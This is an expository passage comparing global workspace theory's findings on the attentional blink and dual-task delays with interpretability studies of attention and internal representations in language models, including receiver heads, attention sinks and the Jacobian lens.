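In the attentional blink, people often miss a second target that follows the first within about 400 milliseconds. According to Dehaene, consciously seeing the first target is enough to cause the blink, even if people have no task to do with it. He also reports that when the first target is so faint that people see it only some of the time, the blink occurs only on the trials where they see it. One would expect this if the two targets compete for the workspace rather than for the eyes.

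Sergent and Dehaene measured what people experience during the attentional blink. Participants watched a rapid series of letter strings that contained two targets, first a string such as XOOX and then a word such as CINQ, French for "five". They identified the first target and rated the word's visibility by moving a cursor along a scale from 0 to 20. The ratings formed two clusters, one near each end of the scale, whereas many should have fallen in the middle if the blink only weakened perception. Slides from the Collège de France (2010) present the ratings as a mixture of those people give when there is no word and those they give when the word comes long after the first target.

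In 2005 Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene recorded electrical activity from the scalp during the same kind of task. The responses to seen and unseen words were the same at 96 and 180 milliseconds, then diverged suddenly at around 270 milliseconds. Two later waves, at 436 and 576 milliseconds, followed the all-or-none pattern of the ratings. Some other late responses persisted fully or partly when people missed the word. An unseen word can thus get quite far through the brain's specialised processes without becoming available for report.

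These results match the 2003 network well, since contents compete only in its later stages. Dennett's view doesn't predict two separate clusters, but it could accommodate them if influence tends to build on itself, so that contents end up with either wide influence or almost none.

### Making the second task wait

When nothing masks the second target, people usually see it but respond to it late. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. A simple model explains it with a central stage that can process only one task at a time. Suppose each task needs 200 milliseconds of sensory processing, 300 in the central stage and 150 to produce the response. If both stimuli appear together, the first task leaves the central stage after 500 milliseconds. The second has been ready since 200, so it waits for 300 milliseconds. If the second stimulus appears 100 milliseconds after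 the first, its task waits for 200, and with a gap of 300 it doesn't wait.

Mariano Sigman and Dehaene tested this model in 2008. Participants compared numbers on a screen with one hand and judged the pitch of a sound with the other. The sound came 0, 300, 900 or 1,200 milliseconds after the number. At short gaps, responses to the sound were much slower. An early brain response to the sound kept its normal timing at every gap, and only a late response, the P3 wave, was delayed while the first task was in progress. The timing of the first task didn't change. The tasks used different senses and different hands, so the delay must come from a stage they share.

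Sébastien Marti, Sigman and Dehaene studied the attentional blink and the psychological refractory period in a single experiment in 2012. Participants judged whether a sound was high or low and then looked for a Y or a Z in a rapid stream of letters, at varying delays after the sound. The sound task could delay people's access to the letter or prevent it altogether. The two effects can therefore be outcomes of the same conflict. A letter that is delayed too long may be lost because other letters replace it, while a stimulus that nothing replaces can still be accessed later.

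In a related analysis from 2015, Marti, Jean-Rémi King and Dehaene trained classifiers to recognise each stage of both tasks from brain activity. The training trials were those in which the letter came nine places into the stream, too late to interfere with the sound task. They then applied the classifiers to trials at lags of one, two and four. The early processing of the letter was nearly normal at every lag. When people missed the letter, the brain activity it evoked was already weaker at about 300 milliseconds, and the late stage was absent. When they saw it, the late activity was weaker, started later and lasted longer.

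When people missed the letter, brain activity for the sound looked as if there had been no second task. When they saw the letter, the late stages of the sound task became slightly shorter. Competition for a shared resource should produce such a loss for the sound, but the loss was far smaller than the letter's gain, whereas in a softmax the two would be equal.

People don't notice that the second task is delayed. In experiments from 2008 and 2010, participants estimated how long each task had taken them. Their estimates for the first task were accurate, but their estimates for the second stayed the same however long it had been delayed. They also judged that the second stimulus had appeared at or after the end of the first task, although it had appeared earlier. If the second stimulus had been in the workspace during the delay, they should have been able to report the delay.

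### The same stimulus, seen or unseen

Ignition also has an effect that can be seen without a second task. If a stimulus is exactly at the threshold, small fluctuations should push it over on some trials and not on others, as noise does in the calculation with a threshold at 0.20. Dehaene and Naccache cite a 2021 study by Sergent and colleagues as evidence that the same stimulus at threshold can produce a bimodal distribution of brain responses across trials, with few responses between the two peaks. They propose testing language models similarly, by presenting an image at many levels of contrast and checking whether the model's internal representation of it switches on abruptly.

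The outcome can also change after the stimulus has gone. In 2013 Sergent and colleagues flashed a faint striped pattern for 50 milliseconds, at a contrast that let people perceive its orientation about 80% of the time. Drawing their attention to the right place with a cue after the pattern had vanished improved both their accuracy and their reports of having seen it. The pattern must have left a trace that could still enter the workspace with help from the cue. This fits Dennett's doubt that the stimulus fixes an exact moment of consciousness, but it also fits the idea of a contest that a late boost can decide.

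The late brain waves are the weakest part of the evidence. *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* (2022) found that the brain signals that accompany seeing, whether or not people have to report what they saw, were early and brief, while the P3 appeared only when they had to report it. Some of the late activity in the blink and dual-task experiments may therefore come from preparing an answer. The interference is harder to explain this way, because infants seem to show it too. In a 2026 study of 19 infants aged three and a half months, a teddy bear held their attention before a face appeared off to one side. When the infants didn't move their eyes, their pupils responded to the face only if it appeared 1,200 milliseconds after the bear, not 400 or 800.

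An all-or-none contest may also be only the last step of selection. In 2017 Marti and Dehaene showed people 12 images at a rate of nine per second and asked them to report the one inside a green frame. A classifier could identify every image from brain activity, so the early stages processed all 12. At around 170 milliseconds, attention strengthened a few likely candidates by different amounts, much as softmax gives inputs different weights. At around 370 milliseconds, a second process made an all-or-none selection that matched what people reported, including their mistakes.

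## When many readers choose the same position

All processors in the Conscious Turing Machine receive the winning chunk and nothing else. An attention matrix for this broadcast has a 1 in the winner's column of every row and 0 everywhere else. Softmax attention comes close to this matrix when every query gives nearly all its weight to the same key. Broadcast is therefore a special case of the attention matrix, and one can measure how close a trained head comes to it.

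### Measuring selectivity and agreement

In a broadcast, each reader receives one content instead of a mixture, and all readers receive the same one. A head can have either property without the other, so each property needs its own measure. Both measures use entropy, which describes, in bits, how spread out a set of weights is. Entropy is 0 bits for a row with all its weight on one key and $\log_2 3 = 1.585$ bits for a row with equal weights on three keys.

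The average entropy of the $n$ rows measures how selective the readers are, with lower values for more selective readers:

$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_j a_{ij}\log_2 a_{ij}$$

To measure disagreement, one averages the rows into a single row, takes its entropy and subtracts $H$:

$$D = -\sum_j \bar a_j \log_2 \bar a_j - H, \qquad \bar a_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_{ij}$$

$D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the rows. If all the rows are identical, the average row equals each of them and $D$ is 0. If they differ, the average row spreads its weight more widely than the individual rows do on average, and $D$ is positive.

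Three small matrices show how the measures work together. The rows stand for the household robot's steering, speech and memory, and the columns for the reports about the toy, the question and the battery:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&0&0\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13\\\tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13\\\tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13\end{pmatrix}$$

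| | Average row entropy $H$ | Disagreement $D$ | Column totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reader picks a different report | 0 | 1.585 | 1, 1, 1 |
| All readers pick the toy | 0 | 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
| All readers mix the reports equally | 1.585 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

Only the matrix in which all the readers pick the toy resembles a workspace. When the readers mix the reports equally, they also agree perfectly, but no report gets more weight than the others.

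Column totals alone can't distinguish three readers with different choices from three readers with no preference. But if nearly all the weight falls in one column, $H$ and $D$ must both be low, because neither can be negative and they add up to the entropy of the average row, which is low in that case.

Most heads should fall between these extremes. The two queries with scores of (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) have an average row entropy of 1.20 bits and a disagreement of 0.36 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit for two readers.

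Queries that read the same position receive the same value vector only if they belong to the same head, because each head computes its own values. This difference alone doesn't rule out broadcast. In the artificial workspace that Van Rullen and Kanai propose, each module also receives its own version of the selected content, translated into its format, and may leave it unused. But a translation should preserve the content, whereas two heads may extract unrelated facts from the same position.

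### Comparing readers under a causal mask

A causal mask creates disagreement even when each query spreads its weight evenly over the positions the mask allows. With three queries, the rows are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which gives an average row entropy of 0.86 bits and a disagreement of 0.44 bits.

A fair comparison covers only positions that all the readers can attend to. For queries 2 and 3, these are positions 1 and 2. Cutting both rows after position 2 and rescaling them to add up to one turns both into (1/2, 1/2), so the disagreement disappears. The comparison should also track how much weight the cut removes, here a third of query 3's, because two readers that give shared positions only a tenth of their attention are far from a broadcast, even if they agree on how to divide that tenth.

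Researchers who study column totals often make a simpler correction. In *Q-Filters*, Godey, Devoto and colleagues (2025) divide each key's total by the number of queries that can attend to it, and *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) does the same to measure attention sinks. In the example, this changes the totals of 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33 to averages of 0.61, 0.42 and 0.33. Position 1 keeps some of its advantage because early queries divide their weight among fewer keys.

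### How queries come to agree

Readers can agree without any mechanism that forces them to. Suppose every query in a head is the sum of a component $c$ that all of them share and a remainder $r_i$ of its own. Each score then has two parts:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{c \cdot k_j}{\sqrt d} + \frac{r_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}$$

The part that contains $c$ doesn't depend on $i$, so it raises or lowers the score of key $j$ by the same amount in every row. A key that points in the same direction as $c$ scores highly for every query.

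For example, the earlier queries were (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the keys were (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). If every vector gets a third entry, which is 3 for both queries, 1 for key 2 and 0 for the other keys, key 2's score rises from 1 to 4 in both rows and its weight rises from 0.245 to 0.867. The average row entropy falls from 1.20 to 0.64 bits, and the disagreement falls from 0.36 to 0.06. The queries still rank the other two keys in opposite orders, but those keys now share only 0.133 of the weight in each row.

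Something similar happens in models that classify images. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione, 2026) examines a trained vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a position. In its last layers, the attention matrices consisted largely of a few vertical lines, so most queries read the same few patches. These models have no causal mask, so the lines can't result from one.

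Herr and colleagues then added an explicit term to each score. Each head computes this term from the content of the patch being read, without using the query, so a patch's term is the same in every row. During further training, the term came to approximate each key's average score, more closely in deeper layers. It predicted attention well enough that they could remove a tenth of the keys in the first layer, rising to nine tenths in the last, and keep most of the model's accuracy. Within each head in the last layer, queries therefore largely share a small set of candidate patches, though different queries can still attend to different patches in that set. The set differs between heads.

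Language models also have shared query components. Godey and colleagues found that in every head they tested in Llama-3.1-8B, the queries lean in one common direction, while their components in all other directions average out to about zero. A key's average score is therefore roughly proportional to its component in the common direction. This direction hardly depends on the text, so they could calculate it once for each head and use it to delete the keys with the lowest expected scores from the model's memory. With only one key in 32 left, a model still found a sentence hidden in a long text 99% of the time.

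This agreement is mostly about what to ignore. In the great majority of heads, the keys tend to point against the common direction, so the shared component lowers most scores. The favoured keys are the ones whose scores it lowers least.

A key can also attract a lot of attention on average without any agreement. Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025), in *Expected Attention*, estimate how much attention a key will receive from queries that the model has not yet computed. They treat future queries as draws from a normal distribution. If a key's scores have mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across these queries, then its expected weight before the softmax division is

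$$\mathbb{E}\left[\exp(s)\right] = \exp\left(m + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\right)$$

A key that scores exactly 2 for every query has an expected exponentiated score of $e^2$, about 7.4. A key whose scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 4 has the same expected value, although half the queries give it a score below 0. Its average is high because a minority of queries match it very well. An average over readers therefore may not distinguish content that every reader reads a little from content that a few readers read a lot.

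Nearly identical queries can still select different positions. Most current language models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on its position, so their scores depend partly on the distance between them. *TriAttention* (2026) measured how similar the queries in a head are before this rotation by dividing the length of the average query by the average length of the queries. A ratio of 1 means all the queries point in the same direction. In the example with three keys, adding the shared entry raises this ratio from 0.71 to 0.97. In Qwen3-8B, about 90% of heads exceeded 0.95, whether the text was about mathematics, programming or everyday topics.

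After the rotation, nearly identical queries give the most weight to tokens at the same distance. If that distance is three places back, each query reads a different position, and the head resembles the matrix in which every reader picks a different report. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) traces the diagonal lines in many attention matrices to this combination of nearly constant queries and keys with rotation. Similar queries therefore don't reliably indicate that readers agree, so one has to check where the weight goes.

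### Sentences that many later sentences read

Some of the best evidence of agreement in language models comes from reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model writes before it answers. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) looked for sentences in these traces that attract attention from many later sentences. The study used DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model with 48 layers of 40 heads, and ten difficult mathematics questions that the model answered correctly 25% to 75% of the time. It included one correct and one incorrect trace for each question. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

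For every head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention weights between tokens to get weights between sentences. They calculated how much attention each sentence received from later ones, leaving out nearby sentences, which attend to each other anyway. In some heads, a few sentences received far more attention than the rest. They called these heads receiver heads and the sentences broadcasting sentences. To find receiver heads, they used kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the others. The same heads tended to stand out in both halves of the questions, with a correlation of 0.67 between the halves.

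In one trace, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four and got 20, then decided to convert the number to decimal and got 19, and then worked out why the two answers differed. The receiver heads attended most to sentences that began a calculation or stated an important result. Across all the traces, these heads attended most to sentences that made plans, expressed doubt or checked earlier work, and little to sentences that carried out calculations.

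The receiver heads also tended to attend to the same sentences. Among the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis, the attention that sentences received from one head had an average correlation of 0.60 with the attention they received from another. The correlation for randomly chosen heads was 0.45, so this overlap is common in this model and somewhat stronger among receiver heads.

Kurtosis can be high even when no sentence receives most of the attention, because it doesn't depend on the size of the differences. Suppose one of 100 sentences receives 5% of a head's attention and the others share the rest equally, at 0.96% each. The kurtosis is about 98, compared with 3 for a normal distribution, yet the entropy of the average row is 6.58 bits, close to the maximum of 6.64. The readers give the same sentence the largest share but nearly all their attention goes to the others, whereas in a workspace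 that sentence would exclude the other 99.

Bogdan and colleagues point out that a sentence's position in the trace also affects its score. Each row adds up to one, so late readers divide their attention among more sentences, which lowers the scores of sentences that only late readers can see. But a late sentence is also closer on average to the sentences that follow it, which raises its score. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that these effects invalidate their results, though they corrected for them only by leaving out nearby sentences. These position effects could explain part of the correlation between heads, including the 0.45 for random heads.

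They also tested whether widely read sentences matter to the reasoning. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from that point, and compared continuations that kept the sentence with ones that replaced it with a sentence of different meaning. Sentences that received more attention from receiver heads tended to have more influence on later sentences. The correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces, but averaged only 0.22.

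Disabling the receiver heads gave a similarly mixed result. On 32 problems, the intact model was right 64.1% of the time. Accuracy fell to 27.7% with the 512 highest-kurtosis heads disabled, and to 37.3% with 512 other heads in the same layers disabled. With 256 heads disabled, the figures were 48.8% and 52.7%, too close to tell apart. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter more than others, but the difference is clear only after disabling over a quarter of the model's heads. That would be surprising if receiver heads were the only channel through which a workspace's modules communicate.

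Training a model to reason may increase this kind of agreement. When Bogdan and colleagues gave the same traces to the reasoning model and to its base model, which lacked that training, the reasoning model's receiver heads gave 1.8 times as much attention to the most widely read sentences. They found no such difference for a smaller model based on Llama, although its receiver heads also gave more attention to sentences expressing planning, doubt and checking.

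A later paper, *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025), used a different method to choose heads. It selected the heads in Qwen3-4B-Base that attend furthest back in the text on average, then calculated how much attention each token received from later tokens in these heads. The peaks coincided with those in receiver heads 60.8% of the time, compared with 22.4% by chance, so the two methods picked out many of the same tokens.

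Li and colleagues also replaced individual tokens with other likely ones and let the model continue. On 70 mathematics problems, the new continuations shared fewer words with the original when the replaced token was widely read, with an average overlap of 0.534, compared with 0.631 for tokens that received little attention. This shows that widely read tokens tend to occur at important points, but not that their influence depends on being widely read, since changing a token also changes the words that come next, regardless of what later queries attend to.

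Li and colleagues then gave extra credit or blame during training to the 40% of tokens that later tokens read most. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 42.1% on five mathematics benchmarks with this method, compared with 39.4% with ordinary training. Doing the same for random tokens made almost no difference, and doing it for the least-read 40% lowered the average to 33.1%.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the method of Bogdan and colleagues to a 7-billion-parameter model and gives each sentence a "broadcasting score", the attention it receives through receiver heads from sentences several steps later. "Broadcasting" has a weaker meaning here than in workspace theory. A sentence can score high because a few heads often attend to it, while other heads attend to something else at the same time.

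### Why a widely read first token is not a broadcast

Readers usually agree most on the first position in the text. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers*, the first token often receives the highest weight in 98% of heads in widely used language models. By the two measures, many of these heads look more like a workspace than receiver heads do.

Shared query components explain at least some of this agreement. GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector to every query in a head, so those queries share a component. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found that the sink depends on this vector, how the first layer transforms the position encoding, and the weights that produce the keys. Disrupting any of these weakened the sink, removed it or moved it to another position. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) gives a more general account, in which the first token's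 key is nearly the same for every text, and the queries in some heads align with it.

But the first token passes on little. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that its value vector is typically a tenth to a third as long as others in the same head. Devoto and colleagues therefore measure a position's contribution by multiplying its attention weight by the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream.

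Using contributions instead of weights can reverse the conclusion. Suppose three queries each give 0.9 of their weight to the first token and 0.1 to a different later token. The average row entropy is 0.47 bits and the disagreement is only 0.16 bits. If the first token's vector is a tenth as long as the others, it contributes 0.09 to each query, while the later token contributes 0.10. When these contributions are rescaled to sum to one, the row entropy is 1.00 bits and the disagreement is 0.83 bits, because more than half of each query's total now comes from a token that contributes nothing to the other two.

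The first token's contribution to the output may still be useful. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that process sound and video as well as text, describes it as a shared bias that sinks add to the output at every position. *Contribution Weights* (2026) found that the first token's value vector tends to point away from those of meaningful tokens, so it can cancel part of what they contribute.

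Neither effect delivers selected content. Under a causal mask, the first position can attend only to itself, so its vector can't contain anything about the rest of the text. If a model starts every text with the same marker, the chosen position and the information it provides are the same every time. A workspace, by contrast, has to carry whatever matters at the moment, such as the toy now and the battery later.

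The first token may even help readers receive different amounts from the other positions. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats the first token's value as approximately zero. If so, a query that gives it a weight of 0.9 reduces the contribution of all other positions to a tenth of its full size. Each query can thus reduce the head's output for itself without affecting any other reader. Heads that carry changing information would be better candidates for broadcast, such as those that Gurnee and colleagues found to relay J-space content between positions, as quoted in *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026).

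### What happens if readers compete

Since the readers in softmax attention choose independently, one might try to connect them by normalising over queries, as Locatello and colleagues did in Slot Attention. The weights are then

$$b_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(s_{mj})}$$

The sum runs over the readers $m$, so each column adds up to one and the rows can have any total. The derivative is the earlier one with readers in place of keys:

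$$\frac{\partial b_{ij}}{\partial s_{kj}} = b_{ij}(\delta_{ik} - b_{kj})$$

Readers compete for content $j$, because any share that reader $k$ gains comes out of the other readers' shares. When steering, speech and memory score the report about the toy equally, each gets a third of it. In a broadcast, each of the three would get a full copy without taking anything from the others, so the toy's column would add up to 3. Such a broadcast is impossible if a column's sum can't exceed 1.

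Normalising over queries also removes the shared component that helps readers to agree. Since $c \cdot k_j$ is the same for every reader, its exponential appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels:

$$b_{ij} = \frac{\exp(r_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(r_m \cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}$$

Content that scores high for every reader is therefore divided in the same way as content that scores low for every reader. In the example with the extra entry, key 2 scores 4 for both queries, and each query gets half of it. Each would also get half if both scores were 1 or both were −10.

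Slot Attention then rescales each row to add up to one again, but this doesn't restore the agreement. In the example, the first query's weights become 0.587, 0.333 and 0.079, and the second query's are the same in reverse order. Key 2 now supplies a third of what each query reads, down from 0.867 under the ordinary softmax. The disagreement rises from 0.06 to 0.32 bits, and the average row entropy roughly doubles, from 0.64 to 1.27 bits.

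The rescaling can also give readers the same weights when their claims differ greatly in strength. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026) describes an image in which one slot has a strong claim to every part and another, whose object is hidden, has a weak claim of about 0.05. After rescaling, the weak slot's weights match those of the strong one. If both claims are even across the image, both slots read an equal mixture of all its parts, like the robot's modules when they mix the three reports. In a video, a slot whose object is hidden can therefore absorb parts of other objects and stop tracking its own.

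These effects are drawbacks only if the goal is a broadcast. Slot Attention is meant to divide a scene, and according to *When Slots Compete* (2026), competition encourages slots to specialise in different objects. On CLEVR6, a set of computer-generated scenes with up to six objects, Slot Attention grouped the scenes without labels and scored 98.8% for agreement with the true objects, where random grouping would score about zero. A perfect division corresponds to the matrix with the greatest disagreement. Other parts of a system could all read from the slots afterwards, but that sharing would come from a separate step.

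Some researchers have required both the rows and the columns to add up to one. This also excludes broadcast, because a column has to add up to $n$ for all $n$ readers to receive its content in full.

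## Competition for limited capacity inside trained language models

Softmax weights determine what each head reads, but every head then adds its output to the residual stream at its position. Contents that never competed for the same query's attention can therefore end up in the same vector and might compete for room there. This competition would differ from a softmax because all later layers at that position read the same vector and so share the result.

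Rescaling is one way that contents could crowd each other out. Most current language models rescale the vector at a position to a standard length before each part of a layer reads it. Suppose a report about a toy contributes a vector of length 3 and nothing else is present. After rescaling to length 1, the toy's component has length 1. If a question then adds a vector of length 4 at a right angle to the first, the total length is 5, and rescaling reduces the toy's component to 0.6, even though its original vector still has length 3. Testing whether contents crowd each other out in a trained model first requires a way to identify which contents are present.

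### Reading unspoken words

Gurnee and colleagues developed such a method, the Jacobian lens, for *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures how a slight change to the residual stream at some layer affects the likelihood of each output word, at the same position or any later one. A Jacobian is a table of these sensitivities.

In a single prompt, the sensitivities depend on what the prompt is about. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Here, strengthening the representation of a spider would make "8" more likely, but in most texts it would make "spider" more likely. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the Jacobian over 1,000 text samples, so that the link to "spider" remains and the link to "8" mostly disappears:

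$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $x_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the average also runs over all positions $t$ and $t' \ge t$. If $u_w$ is the vector the model uses to score the word $w$ at its output, then $v_w = J_\ell^\top u_w$ is the direction for that word at layer $\ell$. The dot product of $v_w$ with the residual stream shows roughly how strongly the model is disposed to say $w$. Ranking all the words by this score gives a readable list for every layer and position.

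A model's vocabulary has more words than the residual stream has dimensions, so a weighted sum of enough word directions can produce almost any vector. The J-space contains only weighted sums of a few word directions, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. If a plane had three word directions and each sum could use only one, the J-space would be three rays.

Gurnee and colleagues number layers by depth from 0 to 100. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens shows mostly noise before about layer 38 and mainly the next word after about layer 92. They call the range in between the workspace layers. They don't know whether the earlier layers have no reportable content or the lens can't read it.

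Editing these directions changes the model's answers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction for "ant" in the prompt about legs, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 across 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step. For the invited commentaries, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the paper's findings on a model with public weights.

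The J-space holds only a small part of the model's representation of a concept, but that part largely determines what the model can report. Gurnee and colleagues split the representations of concepts into a part inside the J-space, with 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder with about 93%. They then asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and replaced one part of the representation of its choice with the matching part from another concept. Replacing the J-space part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for the remainder, even when the edits were the same size.

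### How many contents fit

Gurnee and colleagues measured capacity by rebuilding the residual stream from word directions, adding one at a time and stopping when the next improved the fit no more than a random direction would. In the workspace layers, the median was about 25 directions. These directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions could explain, so most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

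Twenty-five directions may represent far fewer separate contents. After the model read the single word "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". The researchers therefore gave the model lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which list words ranked in the top 25 in at least one workspace layer. If the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read ranked that high at once, however long the list became. At any single layer, only one or two did.

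When all 80 words belonged to one category, nearly all of them appeared within the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet. The unread words appeared because the model was representing the category, which activated the directions for its members.

Dehaene and Naccache thought 25 concepts was high compared with the three or four items they estimated human working memory holds. They suggested that the J-space may hold a single "state of mind" with many facets instead of dozens of independent contents. The list results fit this suggestion well.

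The limit also applies separately at each position. A word that has dropped out of the J-space at one comma still has a key and value at the position where it appeared in the text, so a later query can retrieve it. A text of 4,000 tokens has 4,000 small stores, while global workspace theory describes one. Gurnee and colleagues point out that this gives a language model far better access to its past than a person has, since human working memory degrades within seconds.

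### When a new topic arrives

The contents of the J-space can change quickly. In one list, eight animals came before eight colours. After a single colour, colour words dominated the lens and most of the animals had disappeared. Gurnee and colleagues then used lists of four 20-word blocks, each from one category. Every category appeared at the start of its block, remained until the end and disappeared within a few words of the next block starting. Individual words could stay readable long after the model had read them if the category didn't change, so they were cleared by the arrival of a new category rather than the passage of time.

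Some of this apparent competition comes from the measure itself, because only 25 words can be in the top 25. Suppose "shark" keeps a score of 5 throughout the list. If 25 colours rise to a score of 6, "shark" drops out even though its representation is as strong as before. The displacement shows that colours became stronger relative to animals, but not that the model suppressed the animals.

New content also displaces old content much more easily here than in the simulated network of the attentional blink, which favours established contents. In the lists, one colour displaced eight animals. That may be because the task didn't require the model to retain the animals, so a better test of competition would use a task that depends on the old content.

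### Blending two countries

Dehaene and Naccache objected to an early draft of Gurnee and colleagues' paper because it didn't demonstrate ignition. They proposed presenting inputs exactly at the threshold between two outcomes and checking whether the J-space settles on one or the other. Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment that comes close to this test.

They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and replaced the country's input vector with a blend of two countries, for example 30% France and 70% Japan. They used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences and varied the blend from entirely one country to entirely the other. At each layer, they measured where the residual stream lay between its values for the two pure inputs:

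$$\text{share} = \frac{(x_\alpha - x_0)\cdot(x_1 - x_0)}{\lVert x_1 - x_0\rVert^2}$$

Here $x_\alpha$ is the residual stream for a blend in which the proportion of France is $\alpha$, so $x_0$ is for pure Japan and $x_1$ is for pure France. The share is 0 for Japan and 1 for France. In the early layers, the share roughly equaled $\alpha$, so a blend with 30% France gave a share of about 0.3. From about layer 38, the share stayed near 0 or 1 and jumped between them at a threshold value of $\alpha$.

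For the most ambiguous blend of each pair, the shares were concentrated around 0.5 in the early layers. About halfway through the model, the shares in the J-space part had mostly settled near 0 or 1, while those in the rest of the residual stream often remained in between. In later layers, both had settled near 0 or 1.

The jump at layer 38 is good evidence that something important changes there, because the measurement doesn't rely on the Jacobian lens. It is weaker evidence of competition for a workspace, because the part of the residual stream outside the J-space also becomes all-or-none, slightly later and less sharply. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work by Janiak and colleagues, who found that representations in a model's middle layers stay stable as the input changes and then jump at a boundary. Any network that sorts its inputs into categories might do this, even without a workspace.

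The two countries are also alternative readings of a single word. They exclude each other because the sentence allows only one country, whereas the two targets in the attentional blink compete for a limited resource.

The experiment also varied which country the input favoured but not the input's strength, so it didn't test whether a weak input can fail to ignite. By layer 38, one of the two countries ranked high even for the most ambiguous blends. The shares clustered near 0 and 1 across different sentences, whereas in the brain such clustering appears across repetitions of the same input. Repeating a pass through a language model with the same input normally gives the same result, so the surrounding words probably determined which country dominated.

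### Two silent tasks at once

A stronger test of limited capacity uses two contents that don't exclude each other. Gurnee and colleagues had the model copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits and either farm animals or the value of 3² − 2. The copied text was the same in both versions, so any fruit, animals or numbers in the lens came from the silent tasks.

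The two categories didn't interfere with each other. In the middle of "crookedly", fruits and animals alternated in the ranking. When one category was in the top ten at a token, the other was also in the top ten with probability 0.46, compared with 0.53 in a control that paired readings from separate prompts.

But the fruit and the calculation almost never shared a token. The fruit appeared in the middle of "crookedly" and the answer, seven, at "on". When one was in the top ten, the probability that the other was too was only 0.09, compared with 0.29 in the control. The top ten has room for both categories, so a lack of places does not obviously explain the result. However, a calculation brings in several words, such as "nine", "seven" and "equals", which might push the fruit out.

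The model could do both tasks by using different tokens, with a moderate drop in performance. The answer to the calculation reached the top five somewhere in the copied sentence in 95% of trials when it was the only silent task, and in 72% when the model also had to think about a category. The rates for the other contents fell less.

This experiment is the closest of these to the human dual-task results. Dehaene and Naccache take it as a sign of limited capacity, but say it is unclear whether the limits resemble those of the human workspace. People can do only one task at a time in the central stage, whereas the model held two categories at the same token with no clear loss. The limit seems to apply more to carrying out a calculation than to keeping content available.

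### What decides which content enters

The same information can be in the J-space or outside it, depending on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage with lines of about equal length and asked it to continue. The model broke its own lines at about the right column, so it must have had some measure of their length, yet the lens showed no numbers. When they asked for the length of a line, the lens showed numbers at 20 positions and the model answered 46. Replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65, but didn't affect where the model broke its lines when it continued the text.

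Huang and Wang studied selection by task on a larger scale in models that take in images. They chose 100 photographs with three target objects each and wrote one question about each object, identifying it by position, colour or relation to other things without naming it. They read the model's internal state just before it answered and counted a success when the object asked about ranked above the other two.

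A photograph passed only if all three questions succeeded at the same layer. No photograph would pass if the ranking ignored the question, since the same object would always come first, and about one in 27 would pass if the ranking were random. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the pass rate was close to zero in the early decoder layers and rose sharply within the layers that Huang and Wang identified as the workspace. It rose much less when a plain grey image replaced the photograph, so the wording of the questions explains only a small part of the effect. The same pattern appeared in nine models from three families.

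Selection also extended to properties the question didn't ask about. When an image showed a blue cup and a yellow book, a question about the object on the left made both "cup" and "blue" easier to read in the model's state. In a training experiment, Huang and Wang found that concepts became readable early, but the model only later began to select reliably among them according to the question.

In these results, the question affects which content is readable, but that content need not have competed for a shared store. Ordinary queries and keys at the last position before the answer could produce the same result. The cup can also rank higher without the book becoming weaker. The book did become weaker in one example, where an instruction to ignore it made "book" less readable, although the model answered "cup" with or without the instruction.

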